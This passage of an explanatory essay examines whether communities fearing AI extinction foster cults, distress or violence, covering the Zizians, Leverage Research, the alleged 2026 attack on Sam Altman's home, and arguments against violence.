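A better reply is that somebody else would have built much the same thing. Researchers at Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper regardless of what anyone wrote on LessWrong. In that case the warnings brought AI forward by a period nobody can measure well. If it was two years, those who gave the warnings would have to show that the alignment research they also inspired was worth more than two extra years to prepare. Many of them would say it was, because hardly anyone would have used those years to prepare without the warnings. That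 may be true, but they also have a motive to believe it.

Landau-Taylor's argument applies better to the early warnings than to those of 2026. The most consequential readers of the early warnings were a few founders and investors, who could respond by starting a company. Coxon's audience was mostly voters and politicians, who can't build a superintelligence, and a senator promised a bill against superintelligence soon after hearing him.

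## Do these communities produce cults, despair or violence?

Most people who accept the warnings about AI do nothing more drastic than write to a politician, join a protest or change jobs. But several small groups in or near the rationalist community have turned abusive, and prosecutors have accused a few people who feared AI of murder or attempted murder. All these cases have some connection to AI, though it explains some much better than others.

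### Groups that went wrong

In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, counts perhaps half a dozen small groups that formed around the community and had very strange beliefs. Brennan spoke to ten people with ties to such groups, and to others who remembered the community's early years. Some of the groups seem to have done no harm. The essay focuses on the Zizians and two others.

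Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival led by Brent Dill. He taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and one former member thought this teaching did more harm than the sexual misconduct or the pressure to take drugs. If a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill would consult several others and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. This works even when most followers disapprove. If each follower has a 30 per cent chance of siding with the leader, the chance that at least one of four does is 76 per cent.

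Leverage Research was an organisation with a grand theory of psychology. Members diagrammed one another's minds in sessions that could last ten hours, and practised stating what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated might announce that they didn't love their partner, and then break up with them. Some researchers came to think that harmful mental processes could pass from one person to another. They called these "demons", at first as a metaphor. Rival factions later fought each other with occult rituals. Interviewees didn't blame any one leader for what happened.

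Brennan traces part of the problem to Yudkowsky's Sequences, which seem to promise that people who learn to think well can solve their problems and help shape humanity's future. That promise appeals most to people with serious problems, such as mental illness, unemployment or a family that has rejected them. Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", or acting on whatever a belief implies, and "agency", or pursuing goals even if that breaks the usual rules. Both can be dangerous if the idea is wrong. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the groups, added that members who reject ordinary experts often "outsource their thinking to others" anyway.

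Someone who expects humanity to die out soon may find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but few people have the skills to work on AI safety instead. Brennan describes people who attach themselves to any project that might help, or who spend hours discussing their own psychology because they think their depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction.

The best evidence that this belief isn't enough to ruin a group comes from Benton House, the first rationalist group house. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed. He told himself that "the lightcone" (the whole future of the observable universe) depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He learned, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Residents of the house learned to drive, wrote posts and played calibration games. At Leverage, too, teams with practical goals,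 such as launching a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than those that spent their days analysing each other. Practical work may have kept people sane, but groups that are already going wrong may also lose interest in it.

Ten interviews can suggest how such groups go wrong but not how often. Brennan's interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. This closeness probably made them more candid, but it also influenced who took part. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". The interviews can't test this, because Brennan chose the main groups because they had failed and didn't compare them with start-ups or yoga retreats.

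### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose group of people around Jack "Ziz" LaSota. Her lawyers say she rejects the name and denies having formed a cult, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Reporters have linked the group to six deaths. The table lists charges, not convictions, and relies on WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) and VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026).

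| When and where | Who died | Who faces charges | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | February 2026: trial repeatedly postponed; Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty |
| 31 December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | their daughter Michelle, for murder and conspiracy | June 2026: charges just filed; she has denied any part |
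| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, for murder | February 2026: awaiting trial |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a border patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut, for Maland's murder | June 2026: no trial date; she has pleaded not guilty |

Two of the six dead were members, and a border agent shot one of them, Bauckholt. LaSota faces gun, drug and trespassing charges, but WHYY and VTDigger list no charge accusing her of killing anyone. In June a judge ordered an evaluation of whether she was fit to stand trial.

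The four outsiders who died were a landlord, a couple of retirement age and a border agent, and none of them worked on AI. Reporters describe a mixture of radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Most of the cases also have more ordinary elements. The couple's daughter, Michelle Zajko, had been estranged from them for about a year, and her mother had texted her hours before the killings to try to make peace. The prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, told reporters that the motive was hard to establish.

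Brennan blames an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which led members to think they should always escalate when threatened. This policy has some logic, because people may stop threatening someone who is known never to give in. But if fighting back is ten times as bad for members as giving in, always fighting is better only if it prevents more than nine in ten threats. It can't deter people who don't know about it, such as a border agent who stops a car. Roko's Basilisk, which LaSota reportedly took seriously, has a similar flaw.

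Brennan notes that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody had much opportunity to control him in person, which supports the view that ideas mattered. But Brennan also calls any account of the group "inherently speculative", because the group has no former members to interview, and then treats the explanation from decision theory as beyond doubt. The evidence seems to justify Brennan's caution more than this certainty. If Brennan is right, the Zizians' beliefs about threats mattered more than their beliefs about superintelligence.

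### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The second case is much more directly connected to AI. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to an outside gate. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

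*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that officers found a document on the accused man that discussed "our impending extinction". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the document called for killing AI executives and investors, and in it he admitted trying to kill Altman. It also told Altman that if he survived, he should take this as a divine sign to redeem himself.

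The defence lawyer said the defendant had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI and had acted during a mental health crisis (Newsday, 2026). His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently developed mental health problems, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The prosecution maintains that the attack was targeted.

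He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in state court and also faces federal charges. At a hearing on 8 July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported. His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not asking for that yet. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

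Both explanations may be partly true. A person in a psychotic state can still choose a target for a reason, and that reason may come from ideas that millions of people discuss calmly. Moreno-Gama had joined the Discord forum of the protest group PauseAI about two years before the attack. His lawyer told the judge that Moreno-Gama had started seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, according to Courthouse News. So he was probably interested in the dangers of AI before he became seriously ill, but we can't tell from the dates whether his fear contributed to the illness.

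PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one as "ambiguous". It would be unfair to say they should have foreseen this. Suppose a group of 10,000 has one dangerous member, who is certain to post something ambiguous, and 1 per cent of the harmless members do so too. Moderators would then flag about 101 people, 100 of them harmless.

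PauseAI condemned the attack outright, along with any other violence or harassment, and so did the Future of Life Institute. Transformer reports that people who work on AI safety quickly did the same, while many social media users with no evident connection to the field made admiring jokes, much as others had after the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. Police also arrested two other people within 48 hours on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no link to Moreno-Gama, and police released them pending investigation.

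### Distress, savings and children

Violence is rare, but many believers are unhappy. At least one person left the 2025 Solstice "angry and sad". Brennan describes people who drift between small grants and badly run charities because no other work seems worth doing. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't pay into a retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

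Such testimony shows that some people suffer or change their plans, but not that the community makes its members unhappier. If it attracts people who are already depressed, as Brennan thinks, its members would be gloomier than average even if joining did them good. Blume found that believing in the cause helped him recover. To separate these effects, researchers would need to start following people before they come to expect a catastrophe.

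The community's own advice is mostly to keep living normally. In "AI: Practical Advice for the Worried" (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz told readers to keep building up savings, avoid debts they couldn't repay, and have children if they wanted them. He wanted their choices to make sense even if the world carried on. The argument is strong even for a pessimist. Someone who puts the chance of extinction before retirement at 50 per cent still has a 50 per cent chance of growing old, and decades of poverty would be much worse than having saved for nothing. The argument is weaker for someone as sure of extinction as Soares, though the advice would still protect him if he is wrong.

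Brennan advises rationalists to keep several groups of friends, including some outside the community, and to avoid getting their job, housing and therapy from the same people. Brennan also tells them to treat long, tense conversations about one another's feelings as a warning sign. The community, in turn, should tell newcomers honestly how likely they are to get a job in AI safety, and not act as if people without one lead pointless lives. That would probably help the unhappiest members more than essays about facing the end bravely, since many of them are miserable about being unable to contribute.

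### How common is the violence?

Nobody can calculate a meaningful rate of violence from these cases. Members of the Zizians allegedly killed four outsiders. If the rationalist community has 20,000 people and we count ten years, that is 2 killings per 100,000 people a year, well below the American average of about 5 or 6. If it has 2,000 people and we count only three years, the rate is about 67 per 100,000. Neither set of assumptions is absurd. The four deaths also aren't independent, because the accused all come from one small circle. If we count them as one cluster, they are statistically compatible with a true average of anything from about 0.025 to 5.6 clusters over the same period.

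Extremely few of the people who fear extinction from AI appear to have been violent. The share of registered voters in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely corresponds to more than 40 million Americans. Most of them probably hold this belief loosely, so the much smaller number who think about it every day is a fairer comparison. Even so, nearly all the people at the Solstice, on LessWrong and in PauseAI have hurt nobody.

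Journalists also have good reason to pick the strangest cases. Moreno-Gama worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended a community college, but the headline of Lozano and Oyekanmi's report called him "a 20-year-old AI doomer". Few people would have read about the murder of a California landlord if the suspects hadn't been programmers with a theory about threats.

Other causes have violent fringes too. Opponents of abortion have murdered doctors in the United States, and Ted Kaczynski, who wanted to bring down industrial society, killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995. Transformer argues that decades of climate activism, some of it about the survival of civilisation, have not led to the attacks on oil executives one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This is a fair point against the claim that warnings about extinction generally cause violence. But most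 climate campaigners describe damage that builds up over decades, and few tell their audience that everyone will probably be dead in five years.

Believing that the end is near and certain removes some of the usual restraints on violence. The federal explosives charge against Moreno-Gama carries up to 20 years in prison, which is little deterrent to someone who expects to die within five years. A person who thinks there is no time left for elections or treaties may also stop looking for peaceful options. But someone who believes that nothing can prevent extinction has more reason to give up than to hurt anyone, because an attack couldn't prevent it either. The most dangerous belief is probably that the end is close but one person could still stop it.

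### The case against violence

Transformer compares how a believer might reason to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person and saves several. An act that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, which can make the reasoning look persuasive. But nobody can know whether attacking an executive would lower the chance by one in a million or raise it by the same amount, which would mean 8,000 more deaths in expectation, in addition to the victim's. The calculation gives no reason to act unless a person can tell whether the attack would raise or lower the risk.

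An attack would probably make things worse. Killing the head of one company wouldn't stop its staff or its rivals, and governments would be less willing to agree to a worldwide halt if they associated the idea with terrorism. An attack would also frighten people inside AI companies who might otherwise speak up, as Coxon did five months after the attack. Hours after the fire, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

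The moral case against violence doesn't depend on predicting its consequences. In his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky argued that evolution has made people prone to convince themselves that doing something terrible would serve the common good, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should suspect their reasoning before acting on it. He used the term "ethical injunctions" for rules against doing something even when you seem to have an excellent argument for it. Brennan wants the community to talk more about these rules, the obvious example being the one against murder, and advises people to distrust long, abstract arguments, especially those that end by permitting harm.

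Some prominent people have been less careful. In his 2023 article in Time, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban. He was arguing only for states to enforce a treaty after a public warning, which is very different from a man attacking a house at night. John Sherman had less of an excuse. He lost his job at the Center for AI Safety for saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. There is no evidence that Moreno-Gama heard him, but a campaigner who talks like this is relying on every listener to know he doesn't mean it literally.

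Transformer suggests that political organising makes violence less likely by giving angry people something useful to do. That is plausible, but it evidently wasn't enough for Moreno-Gama, who had already found PauseAI and, according to his lawyer, argued for peaceful measures. Any people whom organising did keep from violence never made the news, so nobody can count them.
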